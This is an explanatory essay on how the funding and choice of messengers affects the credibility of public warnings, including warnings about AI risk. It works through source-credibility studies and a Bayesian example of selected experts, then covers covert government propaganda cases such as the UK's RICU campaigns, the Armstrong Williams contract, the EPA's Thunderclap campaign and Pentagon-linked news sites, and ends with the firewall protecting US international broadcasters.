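# Independent messengers and the funding of public communication about AI risk

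## Why it matters who speaks and who pays

Public communication about AI risk means telling people outside the field what harm artificial intelligence (AI) systems might do, how likely it is and what anyone could do about it. Scientists, officials, campaigners, journalists, online personalities and the companies that build the systems all take part, and many of them are funded by someone else. The *messenger* is the person or organisation the audience sees or hears. The *funder* is whoever pays for the message or for the messenger's work, whether or not the audience knows it. Long before AI, governments paid messengers to counter extremism, discourage smoking and promote vaccines, partly because audiences may believe a doctor or a neighbour more readily than a ministry. A messenger is useful to the funder because people think the messenger is independent, but the payment is a reason to doubt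 that independence.

### Why a government would pay someone else

Some of the reasons are practical. A ministry may lack the expertise, the language or the following that an outside speaker already has. Distrust is the more interesting reason. The political scientist Margaret Levi describes a virtuous circle in well-functioning democracies, where citizens recognise a trustworthy government and cooperate willingly with its policies. Where citizens do not see their government that way, an accurate official warning may fail through no fault in its content. There is some old evidence for this. Two Yale psychologists, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, cite research on a US Army orientation film, which moved opinions less among viewers who thought its purpose "propagandistic" than among those who thought it informational. (They also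 point out the weakness of that finding: people who suspect the mass media may simply resist all such films, whoever makes them.)

A funder can pay for quite different things. It may commission a script, writing or approving the words that a messenger then presents under their own name. It may fund someone who already says roughly what it wants said, so that more people hear it. Or it may fund an institution behind a *firewall*, a legal or contractual rule that bars the funder's officials from editorial decisions. *Arm's-length funding* is the broader term for money that comes with rules to stop the funder from deciding what the recipient says.

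A funder can also hide the payment in any of these arrangements. An online personality may read a script without mentioning the fee, and a research institute may depend on money whose origin its own staff do not know. Such funding is *covert*. People usually propose *disclosure* as the remedy, which means telling the audience who paid, in a place where they will notice.

Each arrangement raises a different concern for the audience. When a messenger follows a script, listeners learn little about what the messenger believes. Someone who was already speaking about the subject may be entirely sincere, but a funder chose which speaker to support. A firewall protects an institution's current publications from the funder's influence, but the funder may still appoint the institution's head or decline to renew the grant.

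### What the name on a message changes

Hovland and Weiss gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. To isolate the effect of the apparent author, they showed the same article to different students under different names. They attributed the submarine article either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

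The students learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly. But the net share of cases in which a reader moved towards the article's conclusion was 23.0% under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. On submarines, the figures were 36% and zero, while on cinemas the distrusted source, a gossip columnist, was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The main analysis covered only 61 students.

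Four weeks later the gap had gone, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen to about 12% and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen to about 14%. To explain this "sleeper effect", Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers remember the content but stop connecting it with the source that made them reject it. If they are right, a disclosure that people see once may stop influencing them before the message does. However, the readers were a captive audience of undergraduates. The experiment also had no neutral source, so it cannot show whether the trusted names increased agreement or the distrusted names reduced it.

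Later experiments support a moderate immediate effect of source credibility on attitudes. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, who put the effect at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations when researchers measured attitudes right after the message. The size of the effect varied with people's prior knowledge, the strength of their earlier attitudes and the delay before measurement.

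This literature divides credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, a definition that *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* traces to the Yale group of the 1950s. Expertise is the ability to know the truth about a topic. Trustworthiness depends on whether the speaker wants to tell the truth or bend it for some gain, and *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* gives commercial gain as the standard example. The two can vary separately. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value hypothetical used cars based on estimates from sources who differed in mechanical skill and in whether they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. A skilled mechanic who is the seller's friend knows what the car is worth but has a reason to misstate it.

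### Not knowing and not saying

A listener can therefore discount a speaker on two separate grounds. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken that separated the two. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict environmental measures. Some participants learned about his past, which tied him either to industry or to environmental groups. Others learned about his audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

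When the speech matched the speaker's background, participants judged him sincere but thought his view of the facts was skewed. When it matched what his audience wanted to hear, participants judged him insincere, since he might have been hiding a different view. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called the first a *knowledge bias* and the second a *reporting bias*. In both cases he persuaded participants less than when he took a position they didn't expect.

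Funding can lead speakers to misreport or withhold what they know, or it can promote speakers who are sincerely wrong, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. Paying someone to read a script raises doubts about whether they believe it. A promise of editorial freedom addresses those doubts, but the funder may still have chosen a sincere speaker because of their mistaken view. Withheld knowledge is an unusually serious problem in AI because much of the relevant knowledge is held inside the companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements generally bind scientists who work in the technology industry, and that these scientists need approval to publish. Outside critics may be free to say anything but have seen very little of what the companies know.

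### When to believe a stranger

Most people have no way to check the character of an AI researcher or a witness in court. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when listeners can still reasonably believe such people. According to a review of the book, they argue that institutions can take the place of personal acquaintance. Jurors, for example, tend to believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers will cross-examine those witnesses and prosecutors may charge them with perjury if they lie.

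Lupia (2004) gives the model behind this in *The Democratic Dilemma*, a set of lecture slides on the book of the same name. A listener must choose between two options, and a speaker, who may lie, tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She assigns a probability *c* to their sharing an interest in the outcome and a probability *k* to the speaker having private knowledge. Without other factors, an equilibrium in which she believes the speaker can exist only if she thinks it more likely than not that they share an interest (*c* > 1/2) and at least possible that the speaker knows something (*k* > 0).

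Outside forces can make up for a low *c*. Verification gives the listener some chance of learning the truth instead of the speaker's version, so lying achieves less. A penalty for lying deters some lies. Effort helps less directly. If speaking takes time or money, she can infer that the outcome matters to the speaker, though this alone does not reveal whether the speaker's interests match hers.

Lupia and McCubbins also looked for these effects outside the model, in a telephone survey of 1,464 people. They told each respondent that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on new prisons, then asked for the respondent's own view. They also asked how much the respondent thought the host knew about the issue and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concludes that the host's perceived knowledge and trustworthiness influenced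 respondents' views, and that shared ideology mattered only insofar as it affected those perceptions.

In the model, a listener will be persuaded if she *thinks* that she and the speaker want the same thing, but she will choose well only if she is right about that or if some institution protects her when she is wrong. Covert funding exploits this difference by hiding the fact that would lower her estimate of *c*.

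### A warning in numbers

Suppose a listener gives a new AI system a 10% chance of being dangerous (an invented figure), and an expert then says that it is. How far this warning should move the listener depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the warning is if the system is dangerous than if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the listener multiplies the prior odds by this ratio.

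An independent expert warns with probability 0.8 if the system is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe, so a warning multiplies the odds of danger by 8. The prior odds are 1 to 9. After the warning they are 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

Now suppose that a funder wants to broadcast a warning. It can choose from ten such experts, each judging independently, and will put forward any one who warns. If the system is dangerous, at least one of the ten is almost certain to warn (the probability is 1 − 0.2¹⁰). If the system is safe, the probability that at least one warns by mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The ratio falls to about 1.5, so a listener who understands how the expert was chosen should raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to only about 15%. This is true even though nobody lied and the expert on the screen believes the warning and would have given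 it unpaid.

| Experts the funder can choose from | Likelihood ratio of the warning | Where the listener should end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 47% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 11% |

A listener who assumes the expert was picked at random from the profession will still raise her estimate to 47%, which is more than thirty points too high. Disclosing the payment helps only a little here. She needs to know how many experts the funder could have used and, ideally, what the others thought. Once she hears all ten experts' verdicts, her estimate should rise to about 66% if five of them warned, but drop to about 5% if only four did.

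The calculation assumes that the experts judge independently. If all ten relied on the same test results and always agreed, the funder's choice among them would make no difference, and the ratio would stay at 8. Real experts' judgments are partly independent, so they fall between these two cases. A low ratio means that this particular broadcast is poor evidence, because the audience would probably have seen it whether or not the warning was true, but it doesn't mean the warning is false.

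### Honest voices, chosen for their opinions

The tobacco industry worked this way on a large scale. In 1954 its research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers, playing up research that favoured cigarettes and questioning the rest. Much of the favourable research came from scientists with no ties to the industry. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated how much damage this selective sharing could do by itself.

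Their simulated scientists compare a familiar option, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. In each round, every scientist tries the option they currently favour, shares the results with colleagues and updates by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no trials and listen to only some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that happen to favour the worse option. Although all the results are real, under many settings the scientists settle on the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain that the worse option is better. Policy makers who listen to a larger share of the scientists are harder to fool.

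The policy makers in the model apply Bayes' rule to each result but don't allow for the propagandist's sorting, so they resemble the listener who goes to 47% rather than the one who stops at 15%. A real audience that knew about the sorting would do better if it had some idea of how many results it hadn't seen.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a slower form of the same thing, which they call "industrial selection". A company chooses from a varied pool of scientists, funds those whose views and methods already suit it, and then leaves them alone. The funding helps them publish and win promotion, so after some years senior scientists hold the view that suits the company. They argue that technology companies, including AI developers, are well placed to do this, and they cite evidence from older industries. Tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke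 and lung cancer, and reviewers with soda-industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Selection could explain those correlations, but so could direct pressure or slanted study design, and an outsider cannot tell from the correlations which of these was at work.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A speaker who loses by warning, such as an engineer whose shares in the company will fall, will often stay silent. Suppose the engineer warns with probability 0.4 if the system is dangerous, half as often as the independent expert, and 0.02 if it is safe. A warning is then 20 times as likely if the system is dangerous, and it should raise the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 69%. The warning is strong evidence because the engineer has so few other reasons to give it. The engineer's silence is weak evidence of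 safety and should lower the estimate only to about 6%, whereas the independent expert's silence would lower it to about 2%.

Lawyers call this a *statement against interest*. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, a court may admit an absent speaker's statement if it ran so far against that person's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *639 F.2d 123* (1981), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated the assumption that people do not make false statements that damage themselves. It added that judges often need to look carefully at a statement's circumstances and exact nature to decide whether it qualifies.

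Ordinary listeners seem to reason in a similar way. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues in which a criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Wood cites several studies with the same general result: speakers who argued against their apparent interest or disagreed with their audience seemed more honest and expert, and were more persuasive. She also notes that some experiments did not find this effect, possibly because the participants never formed the expectation that the speaker was supposed to violate.

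Costly warnings also lose less of their value as evidence when someone goes looking for them. If a funder could choose from ten such engineers, a warning from any one of them would still carry a ratio of about 5.4 and should raise the listener's estimate to about 38%, compared with 15% for the ordinary experts. But this holds only if the engineer really bears the loss. If a sponsor has promised to cover the engineer's legal bills and lost salary, speaking out costs the engineer less. The promise may well bring out true warnings that would otherwise have stayed private, but each will be weaker evidence than it looks to an audience that doesn't know about the promise.

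To judge how far to trust a funded messenger, a listener needs to know who chose the messenger, who controlled the words and what the audience was told about the arrangement. A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a government could disclose its funding in every broadcast and never edit the text, but still have chosen the one expert in ten who agreed with it.

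## Secretly funded voices in Britain and the United States

A campaign called Help for Syria delivered leaflets to 760,000 British homes. It offered advice on raising money for Syrian refugees, and its representatives talked to thousands of students at university freshers' fairs. Neither the householders nor the students knew it was a government programme. According to *Revealed*, a Guardian investigation from May 2016, the campaign existed to "influence conversations among young British Muslims" and make them less inclined to travel to the region.

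### How the Home Office ran its campaigns

The Foreign Office and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, were behind Help for Syria. Within the Home Office, the Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) was responsible for the work. Its staff included social psychologists, anthropologists, counter-terrorism officials and marketing strategists. RICU's campaigns were part of Prevent, the government's programme against radicalisation.

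RICU set the objectives for a campaign, which was aimed at British Muslims, particularly males aged 15 to 39. A London communications company, Breakthrough Media Network, made the websites, films, leaflets, Facebook pages and radio content, and worked with Muslim community organisations that passed the messages on. Breakthrough also helped to form a public relations company that promoted these organisations to journalists. After the material was released, RICU staff monitored online forums to see whether the discussion was changing.

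Accounts differ on who controlled the messages. The community groups said they kept editorial control and that RICU helped them reach more people with their own messages. But the Guardian had seen internal documents in which RICU claimed editorial control. In one, Breakthrough suggested consulting the groups at several stages and leaving final approval to RICU. A former Breakthrough employee also said the government made the final decisions. Both accounts could be partly true, since a group might write its own text while RICU kept a veto. A veto would still matter, because audiences would see only the joint messages that RICU had accepted.

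The groups seem to have varied in how much they knew. Middle East Eye's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'* gives the example of Fightback Starts Here, which had a reputation for being "Muslim-led" and was backed by a broad coalition of charities, but which Breakthrough had orchestrated. An extract from the same article published by Statewatch adds that some of the organisations fronting such campaigns were unaware of Breakthrough's involvement. Researchers writing for the Transnational Institute, who had spent almost a year on the subject, described "varying degrees of complicity" among the campaigns that worked with the company.

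Breakthrough said that the relationship was not covert and that each group could decide whether to mention the government's support. This is hard to reconcile with its own precautions. It expected new recruits to sign non-disclosure agreements and offered to wipe its hard drives after delivering work to the Home Office. It also accepted in its documents that disclosure would have a "negative impact" on the product and on the Home Office's reputation.

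Most of this came out in a single week, and the accounts overlap. The advocacy group CAGE (2016) released its report, *We are Completely Independent*, on 2 May. Prevent Watch, a site critical of the programme, says the Guardian's reporters were the first to publish that report's findings. The Guardian's account is the best supported because its reporters had read RICU and Breakthrough documents and spoken to officials, former ministers and a former employee.

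Statewatch's *UK ‘grassroots’ anti-extremism campaign produced by Home Office* describes a March 2015 Home Office catalogue of local Prevent work, marked "Not for public discourse". *Written evidence submitted by Professor David Miller and Dr Narzanin Massoumi* argued to Parliament that close ties to RICU seemed to undermine several organisations' claims to be independent or grassroots, and named Inspire and FAST. According to *When the UK’s defence policy is to lie* (Coburg, 2016), Middle East Eye reported in October that Breakthrough had links to Bell Pottinger, a public relations firm that had made propaganda for the US government in Iraq. The Home Office denied that RICU used the methods attributed to Bell Pottinger in Iraq.

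The Guardian and CAGE wrote at the time of disclosure, so they could not show whether the groups later lost members, money or followers. The government did not seem to be retreating, at least at first, since the Guardian understood that both ministries were about to expand their communications work.

### The case for secrecy

The Home Office said it was proud of the help RICU had given to organisations challenging the ideology of Islamic State. One senior official put it more bluntly, saying, "All we're trying to do is stop people becoming suicide bombers." The Home Office said the work could involve vulnerable communities, so it had been important to build relationships "out of the media glare", and that people who spoke out against extremists deserved protection. Its guiding principle was whether a partner was happy to talk publicly about the work. It also noted that it had mentioned RICU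 in publications and in Parliament.

Parliament's intelligence and security committee, which oversees RICU, considered the work an important part of Prevent. Andrew Stunell, a former minister who had helped draw up counter-extremism policy, thought it reasonable to support groups that promoted moderation. He was neutral on whether the government should acknowledge its role. Another former minister called it "naive" to think the government could deliver such messages openly.

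The argument that secrecy protects people makes most sense for a small organisation whose members might face threats. It explains much less about Help for Syria, which the government had commissioned for itself. The reason for secrecy there was closer to the one Breakthrough gave in its documents, that messages attributed to the state were "highly unlikely to have any credibility among these audiences". This is the usual reason for using an outside messenger, but this campaign depended on the audience not finding out about the government's role.

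### A rule about who is speaking

The US Congress bars federal agencies from using the money it gives them for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless it has authorised this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has largely been responsible for interpreting the ban. GAO applies it to communications that are purely partisan, that inflate the agency's importance, or that are covert.

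GAO, in *Department of Defense-Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts* (2009), put its standard for covert propaganda in one sentence. An agency may not fund a communication, or contract with someone else to communicate on its behalf, unless the communication clearly identifies the agency as the source. In practice GAO works through three questions:

1. Did the agency use public money to produce the message, or to have someone else deliver it?
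2. Whom did the agency ultimately want to reach?
3. Could those people tell that the agency was the source?

If the answer to the last question is no, the agency has broken the rule and usually also the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not made available. GAO does not consider whether the message was true, whether the speaker believed it or whether it persuaded anyone.

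Many cases depend on whether the intended audience would know the source. In 1986 GAO considered editorials that the Small Business Administration had written and sent to newspapers, hoping the papers would print them as their own. GAO found a violation because the editors knew the source but their readers would not have known.

### Armstrong Williams and the school law

The best-known case is that of Armstrong Williams, a syndicated columnist with his own weekly radio and television show. In March 2003 he proposed to the Secretary of Education that his company work for the department, which wanted publicity for the No Child Left Behind Act, a school reform that had become law the year before. In May the department awarded the public relations firm Ketchum a contract, worth $1 million according to Education Week (2005). In November it told Ketchum to hire Williams's company for a "minority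 outreach" campaign.

GAO's *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005) describes the terms. Williams was to make advertisements for his show, and Ketchum had to arrange for him "to regularly comment" on the law. He was also to use his connections at another programme, *America's Black Forum*, to encourage its producers to cover the law. His company had promised commentaries that would "amount to passive endorsements from the media outlets that carry them." By the time of the ruling, the department had paid $188,543 under the two orders, all but about $2,500 of it for Williams's company. The Los Angeles Times' *GAO Faults Faked Reports* gives the contract's full value as $240,000.

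Williams's monthly reports to the department listed 168 activities promoting the law, apart from the advertisements. One was a column that ran in 34 newspapers and praised the law, the president and the Secretary of Education without mentioning the contract. The department could not supply a text or recording of any of the others. GAO therefore could not check what he had told each audience, and relied partly on his public admission that he had not regularly disclosed the arrangement, if he had at all.

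Williams said that he believed in the law and so had charged well below his usual rate. If he did believe in it, his readers were right about his opinion. But they didn't know why he kept returning to the subject, or that the department was paying for it.

The department argued that it had bought only the advertisements, because its list of "deliverables" did not include regular commentary. GAO replied that the whole contract applied, including its clear instruction to arrange commentary. The department also said that no invoice mentioned commentary. But the invoices did not clearly identify any of the deliverables either, and mostly billed for "professional services", which GAO took to mean the whole package. Lastly, the department said it was only informing parents about the law. GAO agreed that the department should inform them, but said it had to disclose its role.

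The department received only two of the eight advertisements it had ordered. The advertisements themselves were lawful because they told the audience that the department had paid for them. Education Week reports that the department's inspector general had found no breach of federal law, but according to GAO that review applied procurement rules to the contracts and did not consider the propaganda ban.

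### News items with no visible author

On the same day in September 2005, GAO ruled on a $135,272 video that Ketchum had made for the department. It looked like a television news report and ended with "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." Education Week (2005) quotes GAO's view that agencies designed such items to be "indistinguishable from news segments broadcast to the public."

This was an established technique. GAO testified to Congress in 2005 that agencies hired actors or others to play reporters and sometimes supplied a script for the local newsreader to introduce the item, so that a station could broadcast it unaltered. In 2004, GAO had found a violation over videos about Medicare. Its *Office of National Drug Control Policy--Video News Release* (2005) examined similar items from the government's anti-drug campaign.

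The Justice Department disagreed with GAO about the law. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets statutes for the executive branch, had already concluded in *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004) that the Medicare videos were not covert propaganda. After the head of GAO warned agencies about prepackaged news in February 2005, the office replied in March that GAO belongs to the legislative branch and that its legal advice does not bind executive agencies. The office's main argument, quoted in Roll Call's *Democrats Blast OMB Memos on ‘Propaganda’* (2005), was that the ban does not apply "where there is no advocacy of a particular viewpoint". Fox News' *White House Defends Use of VNRs* reports a more practical defence from the White House spokesman, Scott McClellan, who said the television stations knew where the videos came from and suggested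 that any failure to tell viewers was theirs.

GAO gave McClellan the same answer it had given about the newspaper editorials, that disclosing the source to the intermediary does not disclose it to the audience. It disagrees more fundamentally with the Justice Department, whose lawyers thought a hidden source did not matter if the content was merely informative. GAO regards hiding the source as the offence. The lawyers' reading would probably not have protected Williams, who was plainly advocating something. But it would protect a video that gave only accurate facts, even if an official had picked the ones that made the policy look good. Such a selection could mislead viewers much as the tobacco industry's did.

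Agencies therefore had conflicting guidance from two legal authorities. GAO's *Department of Education--No Child Left Behind Newspaper Article* (2006) records that the department still rejected both rulings and that GAO found its reasons unpersuasive. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda* describes a February 2005 Senate bill that would have imposed financial penalties on officials who authorised such spending and let private citizens sue them.

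### Borrowing 980 people's accounts

In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sought support for a proposed rule on which waters federal law protects. It used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's social media accounts at the same time. The EPA wrote a message that began "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it" and asked people to sign up. On 29 September the message appeared on 980 accounts, which had about 1.8 million friends and followers in total.

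GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) found this to be covert propaganda. The 980 supporters knew that the EPA had organised the campaign, but GAO considered them conduits to their friends, who saw only what looked like a personal statement. The message named the EPA and linked to its website, but referred to the agency in the third person, as if someone else had written it. GAO did not find covert propaganda in a companion campaign, #DitchtheMyth, because the posts that the EPA wrote for other people to share ended with the agency's account name, @EPAWater.

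The EPA (2016) rejected the ruling. It argued that nobody had paid the supporters and that they had adopted the message as their own, since each of them had to read about the campaign, choose to join, see a draft they were free to rewrite, and authorise the post. The agency reported that it had disciplined nobody and would take no further steps.

The EPA had a point about sincerity, since people who go to that trouble probably do care about clean water. But the post also led readers to believe that a friend had independently decided to speak up. Someone who saw it from three friends might have counted three separate decisions, when one office had written the message and chosen when it would appear.

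### Talking points, contracts and self-written words

The EPA also accused GAO of inconsistency, which was a stronger argument. Between 2002 and 2008 the Pentagon had cultivated retired military officers who appeared on television as analysts. It gave them talking points, held regular conference calls and at least 16 meetings with senior officials, and took them on nine trips to Iraq and Guantanamo Bay. Its staff called the officers "message force multipliers". The Pentagon also paid a contractor, Omnitec, more than $1.8 million for media monitoring that included reports on what the officers said. In 2009 GAO found no violation, because the Pentagon had not paid the officers for favourable commentary or tried to conceal the programme.

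GAO later distinguished the cases by saying that the EPA had a particular message to deliver, while the Pentagon had supplied information and left the officers to speak for themselves. Farsetta, a critic of the 2009 decision, wrote that Pentagon staff had also helped the officers draft opinion columns and given them feedback on their appearances. If so, the Pentagon came closer to supplying the message than GAO's account suggests. GAO also left aside the officers' commercial ties to defence contractors, although regular access to senior officials may be worth more than a fee to an analyst who advises such a company.

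For an online influencer, these rulings would mean that unpaid talking points are probably lawful, paid commentary needs disclosure, and a ready-made post needs the agency's name on it even if nobody is paid.

A funded group that writes its own words is harder to classify. Williams wrote his own commentary, and GAO still faulted the Department of Education. But the economist Jonathan Gruber published articles on health policy in 2009 while he held contracts worth $392,600 with the Department of Health and Human Services to estimate the costs of reform proposals, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services--Use of Appropriated Funds* (2010) found nothing unlawful. The contracts did not mention public statements, and both he and the department said that the department had no part in his. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services--Contract with Maggie Gallagher* reached the same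 result for a consultant who had drafted brochures and worked on an article that a senior official signed, because her services were not covert.

| What happened | Did the agency pay the speaker? | What the audience saw | GAO's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams's commentary | Yes, to comment | A columnist's opinion | Covert propaganda |
| Williams's advertisements | Yes | A notice that the department had paid | Lawful |
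| Retired officers on television | No, but it provided trips and access | Analysts' opinions | Lawful |
| Gruber's articles | Yes, but for other work | An economist's opinion | Lawful |
| Thunderclap | No | A friend's statement | Covert propaganda |
| #DitchtheMyth | No | A post ending in @EPAWater | Lawful |

So for an outside writer, the purpose of the payment matters more than who chose the words. If a group takes money to campaign against extremism without disclosing it, its case resembles Williams's, even if the group writes all its own material. If it takes money to run youth clubs and its director then writes newspaper articles on extremism, its case resembles Gruber's. An agency can stay within the rule by funding people who already agree with it and leaving public comment out of the contract. The audience would still hear more from those people than it otherwise would, without knowing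 that the funding was the reason.

Recent allegations about the White House would, if confirmed, test the rule again. In *Covert Domestic Influence*, Orr Bueno describes leaked documents that allegedly show an organisation called Vine and Fig Tree monitoring right-wing influencers for the White House and passing its talking points through them in 2026. Gabrielle Cuccia, a former pro-Trump influencer who published some of the documents, says the organisation asked her to help script an AI-generated video because officials did not want it to appear to come from them. Orr Bueno acknowledges nobody has independently verified the claims. If they are true and public money paid for the video, it would closely resemble the Karen Ryan case.

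### A label that leaves out the Pentagon

Some covert programmes have moved towards partial disclosure. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and the company Graphika exposed a network of fake accounts, linked to the Pentagon, that promoted pro-Western messages abroad but reached almost no one. Some of the accounts shared articles from websites whose footers named US Central Command as their sponsor. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026), who had worked on that study, identified what appears to be the next generation of the operation, seven news sites in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Russian and Spanish. The two that The Intercept had reported on in April 2026 said they were the product of a media organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government", but did not mention the military.

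The link to the Pentagon is circumstantial but fairly strong. Four of the sites share tracking code with an older site that named Central Command as its sponsor. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran the original programme from 2008, was buying Google advertisements for all seven. DiResta points out that this does not show who commissions or approves the articles.

The label discloses "the government's role", whose concealment GAO called the critical element in its 2005 testimony, but it does not identify "the agency", as GAO's 2009 standard requires. The ban probably does not cover most of these articles anyway, because the Pentagon's version, quoted in JURIST's *Pentagon media program did not violate propaganda rules* (2009), applies only to propaganda "within the United States", and the sites mainly address people elsewhere.

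The missing name matters to readers because "Funded by the US government" could describe either a public broadcaster whose editors have legal protection from officials or a military contractor. Most people also never saw the label. Posts from the sites' main accounts on X had more than 67 million views, mostly through what looks like paid promotion, and The Intercept found no disclosure on the social media profiles of the two sites it examined. Under GAO's reasoning in the Thunderclap case, a label on the website does little to inform someone who sees only the post.

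DiResta recovered 553 pages from Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America that has since closed. About 70% of the articles mentioned China, and none appeared to show its role in the region favourably. She checked 42 of the articles, with the help of two language models, and found one major factual error. The slant came from the choice of subjects and from headlines that claimed more than the evidence supported. In one case the site connected a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital. Readers who asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether Entorno Diario's claims were true could get an accurate answer without learning who had paid to publish them. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok never identified the sites as government-funded.

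### What is known about lost trust

Critics of RICU were sure that its secrecy would do damage. Imran Khan, a human rights lawyer, told the Guardian that a government that wants Muslim citizens to listen has to be honest with them. A former minister who broadly supported the unit also thought the deception could harm trust. CAGE's *The Home Office is creating mistrust within Muslim civil society* (2016), published two weeks after the disclosures, treated the harm as already happening. These inferences are reasonable, but none rests on a measurement of what British Muslims thought before and after May 2016. Prevent was already facing widespread criticism, so even a fall in trust would have been hard to attribute to RICU. Breakthrough's belief that its audience would dismiss anything from the state was also a judgment, made by a contractor whose business benefited from it.

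Frances Webber of the Institute of Race Relations thought that the community groups would lose trust whether they disclosed the government's support or hid it and were found out. A group that is found out probably loses more trust, though. A group that discloses at the start may have a smaller audience, but the people who stay know about the money. Exposure gives listeners a reason to reconsider everything the group has said, and perhaps to suspect similar groups that never took any money.

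There is a little direct evidence that suspicion can fall on the wrong party. Some people who saw the Pentagon-linked posts found them suspicious, and one asked who was paying to promote them. An X user asked Grok three times whether Al-Fassel, the Arabic site, was "Zionist", apparently suspecting Israel. Users who added a correction to an Entorno Diario post blamed bot farms run by defenders of a government. Across the network, DiResta found only one user who correctly identified the money as American.

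## US international broadcasters and their protection from political control

Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), one of the best-known US foreign broadcasters, also began with hidden funding. Poulson writes in *This speech isn't free* that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) covertly managed and financed it for roughly its first 20 years and stopped overseeing it only in 1972. He thinks much of the international doubt about RFE/RL's credibility half a century later still comes from that period, though this is a newsletter writer's judgment and not a measurement.

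RFE/RL survived the change of funder. It is now a nonprofit news organisation that provides news to 23 countries, and almost all its money comes from Congress, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). In 1983 Congress also created the National Endowment for Democracy, a nonprofit that makes grants abroad. Kirby (2026), in *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?*, traces the endowment to President Reagan's promise to foster "the infrastructure of democracy", by which he meant a free press, unions, political parties and universities.

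Open funding lets a listener find out who pays, but she also needs to know whether the payer can change what she hears. In the United States, the firewall is meant to prevent such interference.

### How the firewall works

The firewall consists of several protections that Congress added at different times. One separates news from official messaging. The US Information Agency handled both until 1999, when Congress and the Clinton administration broke it up. The State Department took over the government's own messaging to foreign audiences, and an independent body, now called the US Agency for Global Media, took over broadcasting. This agency oversees Voice of America (VOA), a federal broadcaster founded in 1942, and passes money from Congress to nonprofit networks such as RFE/RL and Radio Free Asia.

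VOA also has a charter, now part of federal law, that requires it to serve as "a consistently reliable and authoritative source of news". Judges have relied heavily on that phrase, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Abramowitz v. Lake* shows. Federal law also requires the networks to produce their content free of political interference.

The nonprofit networks have further protection because they are separate companies. RFE/RL's staff are not federal employees, and its own board of directors recently chose a new president, Lisa Curtis, according to its Ukrainian service, Радіо Свобода. The parent agency could once decide who sat on that board, but Congress repealed that power in the defence act for 2023.

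The newest protection limits the agency head's power to hire and fire network directors. In 2020 President Trump put Michael Pack, a documentary filmmaker, in charge of the parent agency to reshape VOA's coverage. According to the Spokesman-Review's *How Kari Lake’s dismantling of Voice of America unraveled in court*, critics accused Pack of turning VOA into a propaganda tool, and a federal judge barred him from involvement in news coverage. Congress responded that year with a law that bars the head of the agency from appointing or removing a network's director without the approval of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board, which has seven members from both parties. Marco Rubio, then a senator, was one of the law's sponsors (WYSU, 2025).

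### The case for letting officials decide

The firewall has critics. During Trump's first term, the White House complained in a statement that VOA "too often speaks for America's adversaries—not its citizens". CBS News reports in *Judge voids Kari Lake's actions as acting CEO of U.S. media agency* that Lake, a former television newsreader whom Trump chose to run the agency in his second term, has argued that the outlets are wasteful and should promote the administration's views. A democratic argument in her favour is that voters elect a president to conduct foreign policy, and it is odd for taxpayers to fund journalists who may work against it.

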